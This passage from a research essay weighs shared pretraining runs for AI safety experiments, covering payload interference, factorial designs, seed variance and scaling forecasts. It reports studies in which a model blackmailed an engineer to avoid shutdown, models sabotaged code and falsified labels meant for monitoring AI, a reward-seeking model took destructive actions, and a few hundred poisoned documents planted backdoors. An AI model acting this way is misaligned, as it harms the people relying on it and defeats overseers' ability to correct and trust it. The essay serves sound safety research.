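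Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that documents can steer a model in this way, then looked for ways to break the effect. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work by fixed rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew selected by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and the price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

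The team then repeated the fine-tuning with 2% of the examples changed, so that the cheapest crew was the right answer even though the charter pointed to a different one. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. This difference did not show up in conversation, where both versions showed knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to claim to prefer following rules to making a profit.

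Midtraining also carried over poorly to rules that the fine-tuning examples left out. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a control model. A smaller model from Google's Gemma family improved only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the midtraining documents described those rules without worked examples.

Baines and colleagues ran most conditions once, in a simple invented setting, and they expect that companies have better methods. Still, real post-training data are much less consistent than 98% agreement, so a disposition that 2% of conflicting examples can reverse would offer little protection.

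All this work used existing base models, some far larger than an academic group could pretrain. It shows that midtraining can test whether added documents change a model's dispositions and whether the change lasts. It doesn't show whether dispositions learned throughout pretraining are more robust. The obvious way to find out is to repeat the 2% test on two models whose training differs from the first token, which a shared run could supply.

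### A cause in pretraining and a cure afterwards

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this. Anthropic might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour, in safety training or in training for other abilities, or safety training might have had gaps, so that in an unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs. The researchers now think the gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats, while in the blackmail scenario the model used tools and acted by itself.

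There is some evidence that pretraining plays a role in this misbehaviour. Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name, as though it had dropped the character that safety training had given it. Training the base model on just 14 million tokens of stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour, although the stories did not target blackmail or the other tests. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% with training on a larger set of stories and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

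Training on conversations worked even better, but the results depended heavily on their content. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant's answers also included its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient data was quite unlike the tests. In these conversations the user, rather than the assistant, faced an ethical dilemma, and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of this data worked as well as 85 million tokens of the tailored scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a broader automated audit.

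These gains survived reinforcement learning, which seems to contradict OpenAI's result. The results may differ because the companies rewarded different behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that targeted harmless behaviour, so the later training reinforced what the model had learned from the documents. OpenAI rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, which did not specifically reinforce what the model had learned about good conduct.

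*Teaching Claude Why* is strong evidence that a developer can correct a disposition learned in pretraining without repeating the pretraining, but it is weaker evidence about what caused the disposition. The researchers think Claude probably learned its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a Claude without it. The closest experiment is Tice and colleagues' filtered model, which was far weaker and answered much simpler questions. A company can therefore usually develop a remedy from an existing checkpoint, but finding out which texts caused the problem may require pretraining a new model.

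The remedy is also incomplete across the industry. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

### Knowledge that a model never learned

The case for training from scratch is much stronger when the question concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether an open-weight model could be safer if it had never learned certain facts. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can remove most safeguards added after pretraining. The team pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove biology relevant to weapons, then tested them with harmless questions on related subjects.

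The first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. In one version, a small classifier then checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as safe. The strictest version removed everything flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. They also resisted an attempt to restore the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

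A filtered model could still use the missing information if a person or a search tool put it in the prompt. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a prompt containing the answer.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to reduce the need for filtering by adding documents late in training that contained false information about the same subjects. They hoped this would obscure the real facts, but in this experiment it did not substitute for filtering. The false documents gave no convincing benefit beyond filtering, and they often *raised* the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the documents made the models better at guessing answers to biology questions.

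Later evidence on filtering pretraining data is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that filtering can work for whole scientific domains but seems to fail for some narrower topics. One implementation was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Comparisons are difficult because developers seldom publish how much they filtered. It is also unclear how to filter out offensive hacking without losing the knowledge needed for defence. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* adds that a sufficiently capable model might work out what the filter removed, and calls the approach an open research question.

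These questions suit a facility that trains models of several sizes, but they are expensive to answer. Researchers may discover that a filter was faulty only at the end of a long run, and may then have to train again. A later method, which Anthropic described in July 2026, could reduce the expense. It confines knowledge with both good and dangerous uses to particular modules of a model, which a developer can switch on or off. If a model with a module switched off behaves much like one that never learned the material, a single run could provide both the treated model and its control. Researchers would first have to check this against a model trained on filtered data.

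### Harmful text and the habit of refusing

Filtering has worked less well for changing how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. Right after safety training, all the models almost always refused. The team then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which is harmless in content but tends to weaken safeguards, and tested them again.

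The model pretrained on raw web text now complied with 38.8% of the requests. A model pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful material. Rewriting unsafe pages so that they explained the danger brought the rate down to 33.6%. Adding conversations in which someone refuses a harmful request lowered it to 25.1%, and adding moral lessons in the style of educational web pages lowered it to 20%.

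The team reached 8.4% by also marking harmful passages with a special tag throughout pretraining. As the model wrote an answer, a program discarded the half of the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. A model trained on the tag only during fine-tuning complied with about 30% of requests. Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety has to begin in pretraining. But the 8.4% model seems also to have been trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which had already brought compliance down to 20% without any tag, so the tag can't account for the whole difference between 30% and 8.4%.

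O'Brien and colleagues later attacked some of these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could still mislead the filtered models. The researchers suggest that precise knowledge comes from a small set of documents, which a developer can remove, whereas rudeness and compliance with bad requests require no special knowledge. Examples of harm may even help a model learn what to refuse. Tice and colleagues' results only partly fit this explanation, because filtering improved their model's choices, though less than adding good examples did.

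*Safety Pretraining* compared pretraining with fine-tuning but tested no stage in between. It would be sensible to try adding the same rewritten pages, refusals and tags during midtraining before paying for a larger version. If those safeguards survived the mathematics fine-tuning as well as the ones built in pretraining, answering the question would not require pretraining a new model. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) continues this research and proposes regular "safety reflection" during pretraining.

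### Poisoned documents as models grow

An attacker who can publish web pages may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in a model that later trains on them. People had often assumed that the attacker would need to control a certain *share* of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

In a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly and colleagues pretrained models of different sizes on data that included poisoned documents. They found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, in the low hundreds, although the larger models trained on far more clean text. At a thousand tokens each, 500 documents would make up less than a millionth of a 550-billion-token run. The backdoor was simple, so the result may not hold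 for more complicated behaviour.

This question needed training from scratch because the amount of ordinary text had to grow while the amount of poison stayed fixed. It also needed several model sizes, since a single large run would have shown that poisoning was possible but not whether size made it harder. Tice and colleagues ask whether a fixed number of *good* documents could likewise be enough to influence the dispositions of much larger models. Nobody has answered this with models trained from scratch, and the experiment would suit a facility that already planned to train models with one, seven and thirty billion parameters.

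### What researchers can learn by looking

Many useful questions can be answered using only records that others have published. Maini and colleagues propose a safety report card for every pretraining dataset. It would show how much of the text falls at each level of harm, and how often phrases from 14 categories of harmful content appear per million tokens. Producing one requires a classifier and a search of the corpus, but no training run.

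Checkpoints can show when a model's behavior changed. Tice and colleagues tested their models about every 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining and found that most reached roughly their final misalignment rate early, so fewer documents might have been enough. The model trained with documents about misbehaving AIs became much better behaved at the start of midtraining, even though such documents still made up the same share of its data. The team has no good explanation for this, but another group would know to begin an experiment around that point.

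Researchers can also compare the internals of released models. *Deep Ignorance* released some models that never learned a subject and others that learned it and then had the knowledge suppressed. Someone who studies how models store facts can look for differences between the two kinds on a modest budget, because the expensive pretraining is already done. Many researchers would probably use a shared run's matched models in the same way.

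Searching the data can miss relevant documents even when the goal is only to find those that might cause a behavior. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models can piece together general knowledge from scattered information. A search for documents about deception would miss a set of texts that teach it only in combination.

### If reinforcement learning is the main source

Some researchers expect pretraining data to matter less than later training. Geodesic, for instance, suspects that long reinforcement learning causes much of the damage. If a model can exploit flaws in the program that scores its work, more training may make it better at exploiting them, regardless of what its pretraining data contained about AI.

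Several results support this. In OpenAI's experiment, further reinforcement learning changed the scores on realistic tests more than the choice of documents did. Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the charter-trained model reasoned in writing, it often went through the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them, and still chose the cheapest crew. The same paper cites an Anthropic model, trained to seek reward, that took destructive actions on tasks but seemed normal in conversation.

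However, reinforcement learning does not always make behaviour worse. Most of OpenAI's scores in realistic conversations improved as the training went on, with blackmail the exception. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and saw improvements well outside the domains they trained on. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had not caused the blackmail, though they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating. The length of training probably matters less than what it rewards.

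Studying this requires a model that can complete the tasks, or at least find ways to cheat on them. A strong released model would usually be a much better choice than a new 7-billion-parameter model trained on an academic budget.

Testing whether a difference made throughout pretraining survives long reinforcement learning requires work at both stages. Tice and colleagues changed pretraining but used no reinforcement learning, while OpenAI used reinforcement learning but added its documents to a finished base model. A shared facility could train a matched pair of models and leave the reinforcement learning to groups with the right tasks and software, provided the models were capable enough to learn from those tasks.

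The costs in the table are for one altered model the size of Tice and colleagues', at the October 2026 rental price.

| Where to start | Questions that belong there | Main evidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | What can a model do if it never learned a subject? What has existing writing about AI done to models? Do larger models need more poisoned documents? | O'Brien and colleagues on filtered biology; Tice and colleagues on filtering and on early and late documents; Souly and colleagues on poisoning | $55,000 |
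| Midtraining | Do added documents change a model's dispositions? Does the change survive later training? | Tice and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues, OpenAI and Baines and colleagues | $100 to $5,000 |
| Published checkpoints and data | What does the corpus contain? When did a behaviour appear? How do two models differ inside? | Report cards from Maini and colleagues; checkpoint tests by Tice and colleagues | No training cost |
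| Post-training | Which rewards lead to cheating? Which safeguards survive reinforcement learning? | OpenAI, Baines and colleagues and Jagadeesh and colleagues | Varies with the length of training; usually needs a stronger model |

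## Whether many experiments can share one run without spoiling each other

Ten teams can share a matched pair of models only if each team would have got the same result without the other nine payloads. Two projects have tested for interference on real training runs, and both found almost none, but their payloads were much narrower than many that safety researchers would want to propose.

### Ten experiments in one model

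Bordt and Pawelczyk started their model from the same initial weights as Ai2's Olmo 2 1B and trained it on the same text in the same order, apart from the payloads. For the control, they took Ai2's checkpoint from nine-tenths of the way through the equivalent run and trained it to the end without payloads. Their run covered 210 billion tokens and took 15 days on eight H100s. At October's rental price, that comes to about $7,900, compared with $4,500 in the earlier cost table, which is based on a more efficient setup.

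The two finished models had nearly the same general ability. On 10,000 benchmark questions that the team had kept out of the payloads, the model with the experiments scored 55.15% and the control scored 55.51%. Their prediction errors on ordinary text were 2.6100 and 2.6088.

The payloads replaced 1.8% of the training data, but that figure overstates the disturbance. About 70% of the replacement text was ordinary material from the same corpus, which the model could have seen anyway if the team had shuffled the data differently. Only about 0.55% of the training data was replaced with a different kind of text.

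Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings:

- When the answers to test questions appeared four times in the data, the model's score on those questions rose by about one point. With 144 copies it rose by 19 points.
- Attaching a rare token to a text made it easier to detect that the model had trained on that text.
- Poisoned documents planted a backdoor.
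- The model completed 74.4% of a set of passages word for word, although the team had removed every exact copy from its training data.
- The model predicted a batch of text better shortly after training on it, then lost most of that advantage.

These replications reproduced the original findings, but the sizes of the effects could differ. In the original study of word-for-word completion, for example, the rate was about 40%. A newer model and different data may explain why the replication's rate was different. But if another payload had changed an effect by a third, the team would probably still have counted the replication as a success.

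One of the ten payloads, 1.5 billion tokens of ordinary text, came from a separate group of researchers who did not know the details of the other experiments. Bordt and Pawelczyk describe it as a first test of collaborative experimentation but report no results from it.

### A test for interference before training

Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if no payload changes another's outcome. To check this directly, a team would have to train a model for every combination of payloads, which is 1,024 models for ten payloads.

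To save compute, they instead used short runs from an existing checkpoint. They took an Olmo 2 1B checkpoint that had already trained on about 210 billion tokens and trained it for another 100 steps, replacing about 1% of the text with the data from one experiment. They then measured the outcomes of *all* the experiments. They repeated this from the same checkpoint with the data from each of the other experiments, and finally with the data from all of them together.

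The results form a table with a row for each short run and a column for each outcome. Entries on the diagonal show how a payload affects its own outcome, and the other entries show how it affects other payloads' outcomes. The last row comes from the run with every payload. If its entries differ from the diagonal entries in the same columns, the payloads have different effects together than alone.

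Bordt and Pawelczyk first tried the method on ten standard benchmarks, where they expected dependence because some contain similar questions. They trained the checkpoint on the answers to one benchmark at a time. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. The model also scored higher on average after training on the answers to all ten benchmarks than after training only on the answers to the one being scored. Both results show that the method can detect interference.

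The team found no interference among the experiments. For example, the mathematics problems raised accuracy on the easiest problems of that kind by 45.4 points and had no significant effect on any other experiment. The result was the same at a later checkpoint and in two larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. To measure how much the scores vary by chance, the team also trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any payload and tested it 20 times during that training. When they increased the mathematics problems to 5% of the text, the other experiments' results stayed within the range expected by chance, but the model became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

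At the rates in the earlier cost table, a full set of these short runs costs less than $100, so a facility could afford to repeat it every time the allocation committee changed its selection.

The method could not cover the experiment on word-for-word completion, which removes passages from the training data. The checkpoint had already trained on those passages, so leaving them out for another 100 steps would change almost nothing. Any experiment that filters the corpus has the same problem, including the one on dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. The only clash the team had to prevent by hand was that another experiment could have put the removed passages back by accident, so they searched all the other payloads for them. Ten teams working separately could not do this, so a shared facility would need someone who can read every payload.

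### Hubble's eight models and three checks

The *Hubble* project used complete training runs to look for interference. Its core is a factorial design, in which Wei and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data (with and without inserted texts). The inserted texts cover copyright, privacy and leaked test questions, and include passages from books, invented biographies and questions from well-known benchmarks.

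Training every combination shows how one choice changes the effect of another. With the same number of copies, the models memorised the inserted texts less well when they trained on five times as much other text. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive material in a larger corpus. They also recommend placing it early in training, because their six timing runs showed that memorisation of early material fades. Even 16 copies of an invented biography were enough for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens to supply a missing detail almost every time when given the rest.

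To test for interference, the team trained three more models with one billion parameters each. One received only the copyright texts, one only the privacy texts and one only the test questions. When tested on its own subject, each behaved like the model trained on all three kinds of text. These three runs checked the project's main assumption and used less than 2% of its computing.

This check compares whole subjects, so it would miss interference within a subject, and there are signs that this happens. WinoGrande is a benchmark of near-identical sentence pairs in which a small difference in wording changes the right answer. A model trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences from pairs it had never seen. The invented biographies also affected each other. Models trained on some of them predicted the held-out ones better than the control models did, presumably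 because they had learned the format. Banaei and colleagues saw the same effect with scientific papers. Comparing inserted and held-out texts still measures what insertion adds, but the held-out texts no longer show what the model would do without the payload.

### Test questions inserted on purpose

One payload, a set of test questions, could be useful to every team in a run. Public test questions end up in web text, so a model may have memorised some of the answers before anyone tests it. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers deliberately insert some test questions at known rates and hold others back. After training, researchers can compare the model's predictions on the two sets to learn how memorisation affects that model's predictions.

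For each question i in a test, they then estimate pᵢ, the probability that the model trained on it. They use another language model to estimate cᵢ, the probability that the tested model would have answered correctly anyway. If yᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all questions of

pᵢcᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ

When a question is probably clean, the formula keeps the actual answer. When it has probably leaked, the formula substitutes the estimate.

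The team tried this on Hubble's largest pair of models, because the model without inserted texts gives the true score. They simulated versions of MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in which 30% of the questions had leaked. When the leaked questions were chosen at random and had many copies each, the score's typical error was 13.1 points before correction and 1.8 points after.

The method did much worse when leaking was related to difficulty. If the leaked questions were hard, correction reduced the error only from 29.2 to 15.4 points. If they were easy, correction raised the error from half a point to 11.2 points. Anyone using the method would need some idea of which questions tend to leak.

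The method takes up very little of the training data. A simpler version, which only gives less weight to questions that the model has probably memorised, needed ten inserted questions to calibrate. But the simulation covers only exact copies. It also takes the answers to clean questions from the model without inserted texts, so it assumes that the inserted questions don't affect the others. In a shared run, someone would have to check that separately. It is also unclear whether the method would help with a safety test that a model recognises from a description, because there is no right answer to memorise.

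### Payloads that change a model's general behaviour

Invented people, book passages and mathematics problems are largely unrelated. Other experiments on pretraining data are often just as narrow. *Rewriting History* (2025), for example, describes how to add or remove documents about individual facts and measure at intermediate steps whether the model learns them. There is no particular reason to expect a payload about one fact to disturb a payload about another.

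Many safety researchers want to make much broader changes to a model. The documents about well-behaved AIs in *Alignment Pretraining* were meant to change how a model acts in all kinds of situations, so in a shared run they could alter the results of any other team studying the model's behaviour. Bordt and Pawelczyk expect their approach to work best when a small change to the data has a strong effect on the outcome. They warn that replacing a large part of the corpus could change the model's overall behaviour.

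Suppose team A adds documents about AIs that admit their mistakes, team B adds documents about AIs that resist being shut down, and both measure how often the model deceives people. If the same model carries both payloads, its difference from the control is

Y(A and B) − Y(neither) = τ(A) + τ(B) + γ

Here τ(A) and τ(B) are the effects that each payload would have alone, and γ is their interaction, which appears only when both are present. Someone studying invented biographies can safely assume that τ(B) and γ are close to zero. The two deception teams can't assume this, so they have three unknowns and only one measurement. Even if the payloads don't interact, neither team can tell whose documents changed the model.

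Large interactions do occur. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), some harmful training examples had little effect on a model by themselves but a strong one after the researchers added harmless examples of a similar kind. The experiments fine-tuned small models, so they do not show how often this would happen in pretraining, where every payload is already surrounded by ordinary text. But they do show that testing each payload alone is not enough, because a committee could approve two payloads that each looked inert and then find that they had an unexpected effect together. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's test, only the final row, which includes everything, might detect such an effect.

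Their test has another weakness for this kind of payload, because it measures a base model a few minutes after a concentrated dose. Safety teams often care about behaviour after post-training, where the effect can reverse, as it did for Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AIs. A facility could put every short run through the same post-training before measuring it, but that would cost more, and nobody seems to have tried it.

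### Separate branches from one checkpoint

The simplest remedy is to give each of these payloads its own copy of the model for the last part of training. The facility would train one model most of the way (the trunk), save a checkpoint, and continue training from it once for each payload and once without any. The payloads could not interfere with each other because no two would be in the same model.

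For models of the size that Tice and colleagues used, a trunk of 500 billion tokens costs about $50,000 at the rates in the earlier cost table, and a branch of 50 billion tokens costs about $5,000. Testing ten payloads in separate branches, with one more branch as a control, therefore costs about $105,000 in total, slightly less than the $110,000 for a full shared run and its control. Separate branches also remove the main objection to sharing, which is the risk of interference, so there is little reason to accept that risk for payloads that can wait until the last tenth of training.

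Some payloads, such as filtered data or certain documents, have to be present from the beginning. But the facility could still combine the two approaches by putting memorisation experiments and other narrow payloads in the trunk, where they take up little space, and broad ones in the branches. Every branch would then carry the same narrow payloads, so any direct effect they had on behaviour would cancel when a team compared its branch with the control.

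The branches would also share any peculiarities of the trunk. A random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so repeating the same recipe with another seed produces a somewhat different model. If the trunk were unusual, the results of all ten teams might fail to hold for the next model, and comparing the branches would not reveal the problem.

### How much another seed can change

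In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 tiny models that differed only in their seeds. The models learned about the positions of 5,175 cities from statements about distances and other geometric relations. Yang and Park then fine-tuned them to calculate angles between lines joining cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world. The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on problems that mixed the two groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

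Changing the seed for fine-tuning made much less difference than changing the seed for pretraining, except in borderline models. Pretraining loss did not identify the best models. The task was artificial and the models were far smaller than any a facility would train, so the sevenfold range is not a forecast of what a facility would see. Still, two models with the same loss may respond differently to later training.

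Evidence also comes from language models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studies 150 models with one billion parameters each. It estimates that the data recipe accounts for 49% of the variation in how often models fail to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%.

Other measures vary less between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests the effect of training a model on artificial sequences before ordinary text. At 3 billion parameters, the untreated model's average benchmark score varied by half a point across three seeds, while the gain from the treatment stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The 0.36-point gap between Bordt and Pawelczyk's two models is smaller than that half-point variation and could easily be chance, though the benchmarks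 were different. On a grammar test, however, the treatment's effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. The main experiments in that study had only one run each because the researchers lacked the computing power for more.

*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs to the Pythia suite, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Training went mostly the same way regardless of seed, but a few runs were outliers. A facility that trained each model only once could not tell whether its run was an outlier. Small models may exaggerate the problem. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that models with different seeds diverge early in training, and that larger models slowly converge again later while the smallest never do.

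Let σ² be the variance of an outcome between runs that differ only in their seeds. The difference between one treated run and one control then has variance 2σ². Nobody has published σ for the two-option questions in *Alignment Pretraining*, but if it were three percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, and chance alone could quite often produce gaps of up to 8 points. The drop from 45% to 9% for the base model trained with good examples would be far outside that range. The 8-point improvement after post-training in the model trained on bad examples would be borderline.

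Three runs with the treatment and three without would reduce the standard deviation from 4.2 points to 2.4. At $55,000 each, the six runs would cost $330,000 for one payload. Repeating every experiment separately would soon use up the teams' savings from sharing.

### Seven effects from eight runs

A factorial design gets more out of the same number of runs, because every run provides information about every payload. With seven payloads, labelled A to G, the obvious plan is to train one model with each and one with none. The alternative also takes eight runs, but puts four payloads in all but the first:

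| Run | Payloads it carries |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | A, D, E, G |
| 3 | B, D, F, G |
| 4 | C, E, F, G |
| 5 | A, B, E, F |
| 6 | A, C, D, F |
| 7 | B, C, D, E |
| 8 | A, B, C, G |

Each payload is in four of the eight runs. Each of the other payloads appears in exactly two of the four runs with A and two of the four without it, so their effects cancel when a team subtracts the average of the runs without A from the average of the runs with it.

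The average of four runs has variance σ²/4, so the difference between two such averages has variance

σ²/4 + σ²/4 = 4σ²/8 = σ²/2

for each of the seven effects. Under the obvious plan, each effect is the difference between one treated run and the single control, with variance 2σ². The factorial design is four times as precise for the same eight runs. To match it with separate treatments, a facility would need at least 27 runs, three for each payload and six controls. At the size Tice and colleagues used, that is about $1.5 million instead of $440,000. The obvious plan also has a nastier fault, which is that an unlucky control run makes all seven payloads look effective at once.

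The factorial design depends on the payloads' effects being additive. Suppose that none of the seven does anything alone, but A and B together raise the rate of deception by 20 points. Only runs 5 and 8 contain both, so those two models deceive 20 points more often than the rest. The calculation then gives A an effect of +10 points, B an effect of +10 and D an effect of −10. Team D would report that its documents make models more honest, when they actually do nothing, because D is missing from both of the runs that contain A and B.

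The data would not reveal this, because effects of +10, +10 and −10 that simply add up would fit all eight results exactly. Eight runs can determine only eight numbers, and this design uses them for the baseline and seven effects, so it cannot also estimate interactions or σ. Hubble's core also had eight runs but varied only three factors, so Wei and colleagues could see how each factor changed the effects of the others. Dilution is one such interaction.

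A facility with seven payloads can guard against this kind of error by training eight more models with the pattern reversed, so that each carries only the payloads its partner lacked. In the example, the second set would show an effect of +10 for D, and averaging the two sets would give the correct value of zero. This takes sixteen runs in total, far fewer than the 2⁷ = 128 needed to test every combination. If only D's result looked suspicious, the facility could instead train one extra model with D alone.

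Both designs become affordable if the runs branch from a shared trunk. With a trunk of 500 billion tokens and branches of 50 billion, the first eight models cost about $90,000 in total and all sixteen about $130,000. If the facility trained the second eight from a trunk with a different seed, the total would be about $180,000, and each effect would be an average over two pretraining runs.

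## How far results from small runs carry over to large models

A clean comparison between two models with seven billion parameters shows what a payload does at that size, but safety researchers usually care about models trained with far more compute. Whether a result holds for those models depends on what the researchers measured. Developers can use small runs to forecast a large model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) very closely, and its test scores less closely. There is hardly any evidence on whether results about behaviour such as deception carry over, because few teams have made the same change to the training data at several model sizes.

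### How a scaling ladder predicts loss

Developers forecast loss with a scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size that follow one recipe. The method works because loss falls along a regular curve, a power law, as model size, dataset size and compute increase (Weng, 2026, *Scaling Laws, Carefully*).

One common kind of ladder begins with a fixed computing budget C. The team trains several models on that budget, and since C ≈ 6ND, the larger ones get fewer tokens. The smallest models do badly because they lack capacity and the largest because they have trained on too little text, so the best size lies somewhere between. The team finds the best size again at several larger budgets, then fits a curve to the best losses:

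L(C) = E + K / C^γ

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing, since no model can predict text perfectly. K and γ determine how large the rest of the loss is and how fast it shrinks. If the team subtracts E from the losses and plots the results on logarithmic scales, the points should lie on a straight line, which the team extends to the large run's budget.

The choice of small runs matters. Many teams give every model on the ladder the same number of tokens per parameter, and Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit fragile. The usual formula with separate terms for model size and data is

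L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

In practice α and β come out nearly equal. If they are exactly equal and every run has D = kN, the formula reduces to

L = E + (A + B / k^α) / N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, so many different pairs of A and B fit equally well. The forecast may still be good for a larger model with the same ratio, but it can be badly wrong for another ratio. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model trained on nearly 800 tokens per active parameter, while Tice and colleagues used about 80, so this is a practical problem for anyone comparing the two.

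In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when a scaling law is extrapolated beyond the range of the fitted runs, because they are calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct and the errors are well behaved.

### Marin's forecasts and what happened

Marin publishes its forecasts before training, so the inaccurate ones are public too. *About Delphi* describes a suite of models with compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. The largest has 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 600 billion tokens. The team predicted its final loss to within 0.2% from runs that used 1/300 of the compute.

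The next test was a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) gives the forecast loss as 2.252 and reports that the model's final loss was lower. Hall puts the result within 1% of the forecast, so the final loss must have been between about 2.23 and 2.25. According to Dial, Snowball also finished within 1% of its target.

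For the 535-billion-parameter run, the team forecast a score on Paloma, a standard collection of texts for measuring prediction error. Training loss would have been harder to interpret because it also depends on the mix of training data. Dial notes that Snowball's loss was lower partly because its data contained more code. The forecast again came from runs 300 times smaller. If "300 times smaller" refers to compute, those runs used about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third as much as one of Tice and colleagues' models.

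In early September, about two weeks into the run, Hall reported that it was going "almost boringly well" and matching the predictions. As of early December 2026, it is not clear how close the finished model came to the forecast. Open Athena had called the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to improve the model during training, so a better score than predicted would not count as a failure. This makes the forecast a weaker test than Delphi's, where an error in either direction would have counted as a failure.

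The forecasts also depend on the training recipe. Feuer reports that Snowball's base model beat Marin's 32-billion-parameter model on the tests published with the older model, using about a tenth of the compute. A curve fitted to the old recipe would not have predicted Snowball's performance. A ladder doesn't guarantee stable training either. Marin had many more loss spikes at 32 billion parameters than in its trials at 70 billion.

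A shared facility would still benefit from a forecast. If the run's loss rose above the predicted curve, the technical team would know early that a payload or a fault was damaging the model. But the forecast could not replace a control run. The losses of Bordt and Pawelczyk's two models differed by 0.0012. Marin's best forecast was off by 0.2%, which for models like those would be about 0.005, four times that difference. One of the two models also contained a backdoor, which nobody could have detected from the loss.

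### Choosing data with small models

Test scores are harder to forecast than loss, but often a developer only needs to know which of two datasets is better. To measure how often results from small runs are right about this, Ai2's DataDecide project (2025) trained models of many sizes, up to one billion parameters, on 25 corpora for up to 100 billion tokens. For each pair of corpora, the team checked whether the one that gave better benchmark scores at a small size also did so at one billion parameters. With models of 150 million parameters, it did for about 80% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The team also tried eight methods for extrapolating from several sizes, but none did better than ranking the corpora at one size with the same amount of compute.

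An 80% success rate is very useful to a developer who has dozens of choices to make and can tolerate a few mistakes, but it is less reassuring for a single safety decision. Even the largest models in the project were small.

Marin relied on the same kind of evidence for its 535-billion-parameter model. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team divided the corpus into 200 groups by topic and quality, then trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures of these groups. The team used the results to estimate how benchmark scores depend on each group's share of the mixture. Nobody trained a second 535-billion-parameter model on a different mixture, so we can't tell whether the small runs led to the best one.

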